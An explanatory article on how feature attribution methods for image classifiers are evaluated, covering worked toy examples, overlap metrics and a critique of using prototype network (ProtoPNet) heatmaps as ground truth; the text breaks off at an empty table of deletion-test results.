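# Prototype networks and synthetic datasets as ground truth for testing feature attribution methods

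## Feature attribution methods and the lack of a known right answer

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (such as a pixel, a table column or a time step) a score for its importance to that prediction. For images, people usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. Most methods are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained model and leave it unchanged.

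In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used 20 photographs to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. The researchers then showed ten predictions, including a husky misclassified as a wolf, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier at first. After seeing attribution maps, which highlighted the snow, three still did, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

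Ribeiro and colleagues could know that the maps were right because they had built in the flaw themselves. Nobody has that knowledge about an ordinary trained network.

### How the methods compute their scores

Eight methods recur in the experiments on this problem. All date from the 2010s, and researchers still test them. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) covers nine methods, including four of these eight.

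The simplest attribution method is the gradient, the derivative of the class score (the number the network computes for "gazelle", say) with respect to each pixel. It measures how far the score would move if that pixel changed by a tiny amount. Gradient maps look noisy. To smooth them, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages their gradient maps. In their trials, the maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and using more than 50 copies changed little.

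A gradient can also be zero for a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Its output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, although nothing except x could have raised the output. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, begins at a baseline, an input value that stands for "feature absent" (for images, typically black), moves in a straight line to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way. The score is that average times the feature's distance from its baseline value:

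IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the distance covered from x′ to x. The scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at x′, a property called completeness.

Occlusion needs no derivatives. It covers each patch of the picture in turn with a neutral value and records the drop in the output. LIME, the method behind the husky maps, cuts the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys out random selections of them. It then fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, giving the most weight to the samples closest to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores.

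SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory. Starting from the baseline, the features are switched on one at a time, and a feature's SHAP score is the average change in the output when it is switched on, over all possible orders. An exact calculation for d features takes 2^d evaluations. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this generally infeasible above 20 features, so in practice people estimate the scores by sampling.

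The last two methods use the network's internal values. Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which turn a picture into a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid in the final convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

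### One function, two answers

A function small enough to work by hand shows where these methods part. Take a model with four inputs,

f = 2·x1 + x2·x3,

so that x4 is an input the model ignores. Let the input be (1, 1, 1, 1) and the baseline all zeros. The output is 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

The derivative for x1 is 2 everywhere. For x2 it equals x3, which is 1 here, and for x3 it equals x2, also 1. Occlusion gives the same numbers, since setting x1 to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1, and setting either x2 or x3 to zero lowers it from 3 to 2. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative over the points (α, α, α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The derivative for x2 at each point is α, so its average is one half. SHAP with the same baseline also gives one half, because x2 adds nothing if it comes before x3 and adds 1 if it comes after, and the two orders are equally common.

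| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| SHAP | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both treat x4 as irrelevant, but they score the product x2·x3 differently. The product is worth 1 and becomes 0 if either factor is 0. Occlusion gives each factor the full 1, so its scores total 4 for an output of 3. Integrated Gradients splits the 1 between them. Neither is wrong, because occlusion measures how much the output would fall without x2, while Integrated Gradients divides the total of 3 among the inputs.

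The attributions also depend on the baseline, as Sarpong and Commey show with a product of two inputs. If the baseline here had x2 at 1 and everything else at 0, Integrated Gradients would give (2, 0, 1, 0) for the same model and prediction.

### Checking against people and checking by deletion

The formula shows that a positive score for x4 would be wrong, but a deep image network has no such formula to read. In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient map for a photograph of a gazelle was a scatter of bright dots that only roughly matched the animal. The gradient may have been a poor measure of importance, or the network may really have depended on scattered pixels. Without ground truth, they compared maps by eye, partly on whether the highlights fell on the object. The snow map would fail that test because it highlighted the background, even though it was correct.

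Four years later, *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient-based methods by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), still said that validation is hard because there is no ground truth. Agreement between methods can't replace it, because the methods disagree too much. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features identically.

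In a more formal version of judgement by eye, annotators draw a box around the object, and researchers measure how much of the attribution falls inside it or check whether the highest-scoring pixel does. This measures plausibility, which is agreement with what a person would point to. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model used. A plausible attribution can be unfaithful if the model relies on something outside the box. On the wolf classifier, a method that always highlighted the animal would get a perfect score but be wrong about what the model used. Relying on the background is not necessarily a defect in the model. Sundararajan and colleagues found attribution on the leaf in a picture of a cabbage butterfly, and a leaf may well be evidence for a butterfly.

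Deletion tests do not rely on human judgment. The tester removes the highest-scoring pixels, for example by blacking them out or blurring them, runs the network on the altered picture and records how far the class score falls. A steep fall is supposed to show that the method found the pixels that mattered. But a photograph with blacked-out patches may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, writing that no empirical test they could think of could separate the effects of altered data from those of a misbehaving model or a misbehaving attribution method. They turned instead to axioms such as completeness. Axioms rule out some methods but do not identify a single best one. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LRP all satisfy some form of completeness and can still produce different maps.

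ROAR (remove and retrain) modifies the deletion test by training a new network on the altered pictures, so that they no longer differ from its training data. Sarpong and Commey count it among the more defensible tests of faithfulness. However, retraining takes a lot of computation, and the new network is not the one whose prediction needed explaining. Researchers have since used networks whose weights they set by hand to measure how unreliable deletion tests are.

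Researchers can also test attribution methods on models simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limited each model to at most ten features per review, and counted how many of those features each method recovered. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent. A greedy method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, where changing a single word often has no effect on the prediction. The right answer was known only because the models were simple enough that an attribution method was hardly needed, and success on them is weak evidence about deep networks.

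### Two meanings of ground truth

In this literature, "ground truth" can mean either the features that determine the label in the data or the features that drive a particular model's output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the two meanings. The wolf classifier's output depended on the snow in the photographs, even though the animal determines the label.

A network can label every example correctly without using the features that determined the labels. Suppose the labels in a dataset follow 2·x1 + x2·x3 and x4 equals x1 in every example. A network that had learned 2·x4 + x2·x3 would get every label right. An attribution that gave x4 a score of 2 and x1 a score of 0 would be faithful to that network, but a benchmark that used the labelling formula as its answer key would mark it wrong. In its online catalogue of evaluation metrics, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence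 (DFKI) says the central assumption behind comparing attributions with a dataset's answer key is that an accurate model uses the intended features. The assumption can also fail because of a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical association with the label but still helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature.

Researchers have constructed reference maps, the attributions they treat as ground truth when scoring others, in four ways. Some take the map from a prototype network, which classifies an image by how closely its patches resemble learned examples and so produces its own heatmap. Others generate synthetic data, tie designed features to the label, and treat those features as the relevant ones. A third approach is to write a network's weights by hand, so that its designer knows what it computes. The fourth is to render synthetic objects out of separate parts, remove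 one part at a time, and take the change in a trained model's output as the importance of that part.

### Scoring a map against a reference

Once a reference exists, we can compare a method's scores with it using arithmetic. For example, a picture might have four pixels, of which the first two are relevant, and a method might give the four pixels the scores e = (0.6, 0.1, 0.25, 0.05), scaled to sum to 1.

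The share of attribution on relevant features is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Precision and recall need a cut-off to decide which pixels count as selected. With a cut-off of 0.2, the method selects pixels 1 and 3. One of these two pixels is relevant, so precision is 0.5. The method has found one of the two relevant pixels, so recall is also 0.5, as is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With a cut-off of 0.5, the method selects only pixel 1, so the same map has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

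The area under the curve (AUC) avoids the choice of a single cut-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn relevant pixel scores higher than a randomly drawn irrelevant one. In this example, the relevant pixel scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

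SIM (similarity) and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compare amounts, so the reference map needs amounts too, say g = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). SIM adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel, which gives 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 0.6. Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. The KL divergence is the sum of g·ln(g/e) over the pixels, here 0.5·ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.71. It is zero for identical maps, and larger values are worse. It penalizes omissions heavily. If the method had given pixel 2 a score of exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add a small constant to the formula, which prevents this.

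Whether an attribution method appears perfect can depend on the evaluation measure. In the earlier example, f = 2·x1 + x2·x3, if the Integrated Gradients scores are the reference, they become (0.67, 0.17, 0.17, 0) after scaling, and the gradient's scores become (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0). The gradient is perfect by two measures, since all of its attribution lies on relevant features and its AUC is 1, but not by SIM (0.83) or KL divergence (0.06). If the gradient were the reference instead, Integrated Gradients would fall short on SIM and KL divergence.

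## Using a prototype network's own heatmap as the reference

A prototype network compares patches of an image with learned examples, called prototypes, and adds up the similarities to compute a class score. A heatmap of those similarities therefore shows numbers that went into the prediction, without needing a post-hoc method. Many later prototype networks build on ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. They claimed that its explanations are "actually used during classification".

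Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, also regard a prototype network's reasoning as correct by design, because the model and its explanation are the same function. They make an exception for the step that turns the network's small internal grid into a picture, which isn't guaranteed to highlight the right pixels.

If the claim holds, the heatmap is an attractive reference map because it is available for ordinary photographs and medical scans, and doesn't rely on human judgement, as annotated boxes do, or on altered images, as deletion tests do. Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, used ProtoPNet this way to rank eight attribution methods on images of lymph node tissue.

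### From picture to class score

ProtoPNet begins with a convolutional network that turns a 224×224 photograph into a 7×7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of numbers describing the region of the photograph around it. Chen and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a list length of 128, 256 or 512. A prototype is a list of the same length. In the main experiment, on photographs of 200 bird species, each species had ten prototypes.

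For each cell z and each prototype p, the network computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² and converts it into a similarity:

s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

The small positive constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the cell and the prototype coincide. The similarity is then at its maximum, log(1/ε), and it falls towards zero as the distance grows. Repeating the calculation for all 49 cells gives the prototype's similarity map. Max pooling keeps only the map's largest value, which measures how strongly the prototype is present anywhere in the picture. The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the prototypes' pooled values, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

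Chen and colleagues draw the heatmap by enlarging the 7×7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and laying it on top. In a picture of a red-bellied woodpecker, one prototype of that species matched the bird's head with a similarity of 6.499 and another matched its wing with 4.392. The network multiplied both values by their weights and added the results to its score for that species.

A 2×2 grid with two numbers per cell gives an example small enough to work through by hand. There are two classes with one prototype each, at (0.8, 0.2) for class A and (0.2, 0.6) for class B, and ε is 0.01.

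| Cell | Values | d² to A's prototype | Similarity to A | d² to B's prototype | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.01 | 3.92 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| Top right | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.25 | 1.57 | 0.09 | 2.39 |
| Bottom left | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.53 | 1.04 | 0.25 | 1.57 |
| Bottom right | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.36 | 1.30 | 0.16 | 1.92 |

Max pooling keeps 3.92 for A's prototype and 2.39 for B's. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Class A therefore scores 3.92 − 0.5 × 2.39 = 2.73, class B scores 2.39 − 0.5 × 3.92 = 0.43, and the softmax gives A a probability of about 0.91.

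Even in this idealized case, the heatmap for A's prototype shows all four similarities, although only the top-left one entered the score. The bottom-right value could rise from 1.30 to 3 without changing the prediction.

### Training the prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, Chen and colleagues hold the last layer's weights at 1 and −0.5 and train the convolutional network and the prototypes together. The loss they minimize is the usual classification error plus two further terms:

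loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

The cluster term, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any cell of an image and any prototype of the correct class, averaged over the training images. Lowering it pulls at least one cell of every bird image towards a prototype of the bird's own species. The separation term, Sep, is the same average for prototypes of the wrong classes, negated, so lowering it pushes cells away from those prototypes. The aim is for each species' prototypes to represent features that other species lack.

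At this point a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest grid cell from any training image of the same class. The prototype is then the network's encoding of a patch that someone can look at. To display it, Chen and colleagues crop that training image to the smallest rectangle containing the top 5 per cent of the enlarged similarity map.

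Moving the prototypes could change what the network predicts. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if each prototype moves only slightly and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. For m prototypes per class, the required gap is 2m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where δ, between 0 and 1, limits the movement. With ten prototypes per class, the gap must be at least 13.9, which is large compared with single similarities of 4 to 6. The theorem is a reason to expect little change, but it doesn't cover predictions where the top two scores are close.

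The third stage trains only the last layer and keeps the prototypes and the convolutional network fixed. A penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is species A because it lacks a feature of species B". In the small example, the scores would become 3.92 and 2.39, and the probability of A would fall to 0.82.

Adding a prototype layer reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. In 2018, Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on the bird photographs with six backbones, the convolutional part of the network. Its accuracy was within 3.5 percentage points of an ordinary network with the same backbone in all six cases, and higher in two. A reference network needs to be accurate because a poor classifier would be little help in understanding how good ones work.

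### Eight attribution methods on lymph node tissue

Amorim and colleagues used PatchCamelyon, a dataset of 327,680 patches, each 96×96 pixels, cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes. The task is to classify each patch as malignant or benign. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (Veeling, Linmans and colleagues, 2018) derived the dataset from an earlier challenge on detecting the spread of breast cancer. The two classes are balanced, according to *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020).

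Amorim and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional neural network (CNN) and a ProtoPNet for each of three backbones, DenseNet121, ResNet18 and ResNet152. All the CNNs were pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The ProtoPNets differed from the original design only in averaging the top 5 per cent of cells for each prototype instead of keeping just the best-matching cell. This spreads the evidence over more of the picture if the grid is fine enough. In the 2×2 example, averaging the best two cells would change A's pooled value from 3.92 to 2.75.

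They then used eight methods to draw saliency maps from the CNNs for the test images: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, occlusion, LIME, GradientSHAP, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. GradientSHAP approximates SHAP scores using gradients. Deconvolution sends the activity of the network's inner layers back to the pixels through a second network that performs the opposite operations. Guided backpropagation combines deconvolution with the gradient and masks out negative values on the way back.

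Amorim and colleagues selected four prototypes from each ProtoPNet and used their similarity maps as the reference. They scored each saliency map's overlap with the reference using ten measures, nearly all from research on predicting where people look in a picture. Five were SIM, KL divergence and three versions of AUC. The others were the linear correlation between the maps (CC), the mean absolute error, the mean squared error, the average standardized score of the saliency map at the reference's strongest pixels (NSS), and information gain, which compares the saliency map with a baseline map. They ranked the eight methods on each measure, from 1 for the greatest overlap to 8 for the least, and averaged each method's ten ranks.

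The table below gives each method's rank on each backbone, averaged over the four prototypes. The final column is the average over all twelve prototypes.

| Method | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | ResNet18 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.50 | 2.58 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.63 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 3.14 |
| Gradient | 3.70 | 4.08 | 4.63 | 4.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.56 |
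| Deconvolution | 6.20 | 4.08 | 4.23 | 4.83 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.60 | 5.53 | 4.90 | 5.01 |
| GradientSHAP | 5.35 | 5.15 | 6.18 | 5.56 |
| LIME | 5.90 | 6.88 | 5.03 | 5.93 |

Amorim and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad and occlusion overlap most with ProtoPNet, and deconvolution and LIME least. The results fit the claim about SmoothGrad and occlusion well, with one exception that isn't visible in the averages. For the first ResNet152 prototype, SmoothGrad comes seventh of eight methods, with a rank of 5.0, and deconvolution comes second, with 3.6.

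The evidence for placing deconvolution at the bottom is weaker, because that ranking depends on its results on DenseNet121. Deconvolution does better than guided backpropagation and GradientSHAP on both ResNets, and it ranks fifth over all twelve prototypes. There is a stronger case for placing GradientSHAP at the bottom with LIME.

Ranks also don't measure how closely each map matched the reference. A method can rank first even if its overlap is poor, and the paper reports only the ranks, not the SIM or AUC values.

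### What the significance test can support

To decide which differences in rank were more than chance, Amorim and colleagues used the Nemenyi test as described by Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. Two methods count as different at the 5 per cent level if their average ranks lie at least a critical difference apart:

CD = q · √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets and q is a value from a table. Amorim and colleagues use k = 8 and N = 10 and report a critical difference of 2.949.

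The critical difference of 2.949 appears to be a mistake. Demšar's table gives q = 3.031 for eight methods, and multiplying by √(72/60), or 1.095, gives 3.32, which should be the critical difference. The same table lists 2.949 as q for seven methods, so someone may have read the neighbouring column and left out the square root.

Amorim and colleagues report that, on DenseNet121, SmoothGrad differs significantly from both deconvolution and LIME for all four prototypes. After the correction, this holds only for prototypes 1 and 2, where SmoothGrad leads deconvolution by 4.0 and LIME by 3.4. For prototypes 3 and 4, the largest gap between any two methods is 3.2, so no two methods differ significantly.

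Across all three backbones, deconvolution performs significantly worse than SmoothGrad for only those two prototypes, and never significantly worse than occlusion. LIME performs significantly worse than at least one of the two leaders for six of the twelve prototypes, and GradientSHAP for seven.

A larger problem is that Amorim and colleagues used ten measures on one dataset as the test's sample. For Demšar, N counts independent datasets, and the variation between them shows whether a difference is likely to recur. Several of the ten measures also capture almost the same thing. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the three AUC versions as an approximation of another and finds that the two score maps similarly. The mean absolute error and the mean squared error are also closely related.

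The critical difference rises when the measures carry less independent information. If the ten measures carried only as much information as five independent ones (a number chosen for illustration), the critical difference would be 4.70. Only occlusion's lead over LIME, for three of the ResNet152 prototypes, would exceed it. Even then, the test would show only that the ranking holds across ways of measuring overlap on these images, not that it would hold for other images or networks.

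Having twelve prototypes doesn't make up for this, because some of them give nearly the same ranks. On DenseNet121, all eight methods have identical ranks for prototypes 1 and 2, and the ranks for prototypes 3 and 4 differ only for SmoothGrad, by 0.1. The ranks for prototypes 2 and 3 of ResNet152 are just as close. We would see this if the prototypes in each pair had nearly the same similarity maps.

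### Two networks in one comparison

The statistical problems could be fixed, but the design has a more basic one. The saliency maps come from the CNNs, while the reference maps come from the ProtoPNets, which were trained separately and have different weights. An attribution method that explained the CNN perfectly need not match the ProtoPNet's heatmap unless both networks relied on the same pixels.

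Amorim and colleagues address this by comparing the two networks' predictions. For each backbone, the networks gave the same label to between 95.4 and 97.5 per cent of the test images, which the paper takes as a sign that they behave alike. But two accurate classifiers must agree on most images, even if they rely on different parts of the image. The last column below shows how often the networks would agree if their errors were independent.

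| Backbone | ProtoPNet accuracy | CNN accuracy | Same label | Same label if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 98.1% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | 97.0% | 97.8% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| ResNet152 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 92.1% |

For DenseNet121, the agreement expected if errors were independent is 0.981 × 0.975 for the images both networks get right, plus 0.019 × 0.025 for those both get wrong, or about 95.7%. The observed agreement is about two or three percentage points higher, so the networks tend to fail on the same images. They may rely on the same cues, or some patches may be so blurred or wrongly labelled that any classifier would get them wrong.

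The comparison probably also covers only the networks' labels, not their confidence. Each network's reported AUC is within 0.0001 of its accuracy. With balanced classes, AUC equals accuracy when it is calculated from yes-or-no answers instead of graded confidence. Two networks could give a patch the same label with very different confidence, and these figures wouldn't show the difference.

Even if the two networks agreed perfectly, they might be using different features, because two features that always occur together, like x1 and x4 in the earlier example, lead to the same answers. Such pairs could easily occur in tissue. Suppose that malignant patches tend to have both enlarged nuclei and a disturbed texture between the nuclei. A CNN that used the nuclei and a ProtoPNet that used the texture would agree on almost every patch. Scored against the ProtoPNet's heatmap, a faithful map of the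 CNN would do badly, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the texture would do well.

The two networks may have some features in common because they share a backbone design and training images. But the cluster and separation terms are meant to change what the ProtoPNet learns, and the paper doesn't measure how much the two networks differ. Deconvolution has a worse average on DenseNet121 (6.2) than on ResNet152 (4.1). The method may work worse on DenseNets, or that particular CNN and ProtoPNet may have relied on different tissue.

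Researchers could avoid the difficulty by running all eight methods on the ProtoPNet and comparing the results with that same network's similarity maps. ProtoPNet is a neural network trained by gradient descent, so gradients can pass through it from the class score to the pixels. Occlusion and LIME need only its outputs. Amorim and colleagues ran the eight methods only on the CNNs.

### One prototype and a coarse grid

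Using a single prototype's similarity map as the reference creates another mismatch, because an attribution method explains the class score, which combines all the prototypes. In the 2×2 example with the starting weights, the score for class A rises with the top-left cell's similarity to A's prototype and falls with the top-right cell's similarity to B's. A faithful attribution would therefore be positive at the top left and negative at the top right. But the similarity map for A's prototype has no negative values, and its second-highest value is at the top right.

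Summing the maps of all the prototypes, each multiplied by its weight in the last layer, would come closer to explaining the class score. Alternatively, applying the attribution methods to one prototype's pooled similarity would make their results comparable to that prototype's map. Amorim and colleagues did neither. They also don't state in the text which class each of the four prototypes belongs to, which matters because several of the methods give negative scores to evidence for a benign result.

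The coarseness of the reference affects the ranking more directly. The heatmap is stretched from a small grid, so it shows soft blobs whatever the image contains. ProtoPNet's heatmap for a bird photograph has 49 separate values spread over 50,176 pixels. A heatmap for a 96×96 tissue patch would have only nine, in a 3×3 grid, if the backbone shrank the patch by the same factor and the patch wasn't enlarged first.

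Some measures reward attributions for being spread out. Scaled to sum to 1, the similarities to A's prototype in the example are 0.50, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.17. An attribution that puts everything on the top-left cell, the only one that set the pooled value, gets a SIM of 0.50. An attribution that gives all four cells the same score, and so contains no information, gets 0.75. AUC would rank the two maps in the opposite order. With the top-left cell marked as the relevant one, the first map would score 1 and the flat map 0.5.

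The same thing happens with real data on eye movements. Bylinskii and colleagues compared two ways of predicting where a group of people would look in a picture: the recorded gaze of a single person, and a central blob that did not depend on the picture. The blob scored better on SIM (0.45 to 0.38) and on KL divergence (1.24 to 6.19, where lower is better). The single person's gaze scored better on CC (0.53 to 0.38) and on AUC, though only by 0.80 to 0.78. They also found that even a map with exactly the right location reaches the maximum SIM only if it has the same amount of blur as the reference.

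SmoothGrad averages away fine detail, and occlusion scores whole regions at a time, so their maps are somewhat coarse, like the reference. Amorim and colleagues acknowledge this for SmoothGrad, writing that its result makes sense because its maps are less fine-grained and ProtoPNet's have a low resolution. They also suggest that SmoothGrad and occlusion did well because their maps are sparse, but guided backpropagation, which they also describe as sparse, ranked sixth on average.

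We don't know how much of the ranking comes from smoothness. Blurring all eight sets of maps equally before scoring them would help to show this, as would scoring a central blob as a ninth method. If the blob scored higher than Integrated Gradients, for example, that would not mean it explained the CNN better.

For future work, Amorim and colleagues propose getting a finer reference from IAIA-BL, an extension of ProtoPNet that also learns from regions marked by experts. A finer reference could reduce the advantage of smooth methods. But the reference network would learn to focus on the regions pathologists mark, while the CNN learned from labels alone, so the two networks might be less alike than before.

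### Work on the prototypes themselves

Few other studies appear to use a prototype network's heatmap to grade attribution methods. More of the later work examines the prototype networks themselves. Nauta and Seifert observed in 2023 that most evaluation procedures were made for post-hoc methods and that researchers had done little to evaluate self-explaining models. Some researchers have since scored prototype networks on FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds with removable parts.

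In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) start from the same premise as Amorim and colleagues, that post-hoc explanations are unreliable because they come from a second model. They trained ProtoPNet and two related networks on three collections of mammograms, and all three networks classified about as well as ordinary ones. They then used the one collection with detailed annotations to check whether the prototypes corresponded to anything a radiologist would recognize. A prototype counted as relevant if the matching patch covered the centre of a marked abnormality in at least one of the training images that matched it best. They also measured whether each relevant prototype responded to one type of abnormality or several. They judged the prototypes not yet good enough on either count, and found too little variety among them.

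These results don't rule out using similarity maps as a reference. A prototype that matches ordinary breast tissue may be useless to a radiologist and still drive the prediction, as snow drove the wolf classifier's, and a faithful attribution should show it. Chen and colleagues also found prototypes that matched background patches in the bird photographs and gave a procedure for pruning them. But when a reference is built from only a few prototypes, it matters which ones are chosen, because the map of a prototype with a small weight in the last layer accurately records a similarity that hardly affected the class score.

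## Whether a prototype network's heatmap shows what the network used

A prototype network's heatmap can serve as a reference only if the class score is a weighted sum of similarities and the enlarged grid of similarities shows which pixels each similarity came from. The first condition is true by construction, but Nauta and Seifert noted that the second isn't guaranteed. Chen and colleagues criticized earlier methods that added prototypes to an already trained network, because the network didn't use those prototypes in its computation. ProtoPNet does use its similarities to compute the class score, but it doesn't use the enlarged grid.

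*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) tests the two claims separately against a list of axioms. A weighted sum satisfies all of them. The heatmap fails completeness, because a prototype's pooled similarity comes from one cell while the heatmap shows every cell. It also fails the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature the output doesn't depend on.

### A cell can depend on pixels outside its square

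Upsampling enlarges a small grid to the size of the image. It treats each cell as a summary of the square of pixels directly underneath it, with some blending at the edges.

Upsampling can assign a heatmap cell only some of the pixels that can affect it. For example, a network might take a row of nine pixels, x1 to x9, as input. The first layer computes nine values, each from one pixel and its two neighbours, with zeros beyond the ends of the row. The second layer combines these values in threes to make three cells. Upsampling assigns pixels 4 to 6 to the middle cell, but the fourth value also uses pixel 3, and the sixth also uses pixel 7. The middle cell's receptive field, the set of pixels that can affect it, therefore runs from pixel 3 to pixel 7.

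How much this matters depends on the weights. If both layers take plain averages, then

middle cell = (x3 + 2·x4 + 3·x5 + 2·x6 + x7)/9

and 78 per cent of the weight falls on the three pixels that upsampling assigns to the cell. With a second layer of the first kind, the share is 70 per cent. With a third it is 63 per cent, and the cell depends on all nine pixels. Upsampling would still be roughly right.

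Training can also produce weights that make the heatmap highlight pixels that don't affect the pooled similarity. Suppose each first-layer value copies the pixel to its left, and each cell copies the first of its three values. The middle cell then equals x3. Let the prototype and x3 both be 1, and every other pixel be 0. With ε at 0.01, the middle cell has a similarity of 4.61 and the other two have 0.68. The heatmap is brightest over pixels 4 to 6, which are all zero. Changing those three pixels in any way leaves the pooled similarity at 4.61, while setting pixel 3 to zero lowers it to 0.68.

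Wolf and colleagues use a two-dimensional example of the same kind, in which only the top-left pixel of a 3×3 image activates the bottom-right cell of a 2×2 grid. The example proves that the heatmap can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often trained networks learn such weights.

### How far the receptive fields reach

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that finds the exact block of pixels that can affect each cell, and reports the average block size over the grid. For most of the architectures in earlier work on prototype networks, the average was 100 per cent of the image, so every cell could depend on every pixel. The lowest average was about 70 per cent, for VGG19. DenseNet121 and ResNet152, two of the three backbones that Amorim and colleagues used to rank attribution methods, are both listed at 100 per cent.

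A proposed alternative heatmap assigns each cell's similarity to every pixel in that cell's receptive field and keeps the highest value where fields overlap. If every field covers the whole photograph, this map has the same value everywhere, so it wouldn't indicate a false location but would be useless as a reference.

An upsampled map may still be right when the field is 100 per cent, because some pixels in the field may hardly matter. In the averaging example with three layers of the first kind, the field covers all nine pixels, but the outermost have a weight of 1/81 and the central one has 19/81. To find out which pixels matter in a trained network, researchers have to change some and measure how the similarity changes.

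### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, ran this test on ProtoPNet and on ProtoTree, which uses the similarities to route an image through a decision tree instead of adding them up. For each prototype, they took the best-matching cell and ranked the pixels by their importance to its similarity with each of three methods: upsampling, SmoothGrad×input and Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP). SmoothGrad×input multiplies the SmoothGrad map by the pixel values. PRP is a version of LRP that starts from the similarity instead of the class score. It applies a special rule to the layer that computes similarities, then passes the relevance back through the backbone to the pixels.

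They deleted the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1 per cent of the image, up to 2 per cent, and at each step divided the cell's new similarity by its original similarity. An average ratio near 1 means the deleted pixels had little effect on the similarity. They stopped at 2 per cent to limit how much the test images differed from the network's training data.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) added a random ranking as a control in a shorter paper, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. The table gives their average ratios for test images. A lower ratio indicates a more faithful map.

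| Network and backbone | Photographs | Upsampling | SmoothGrad×input | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
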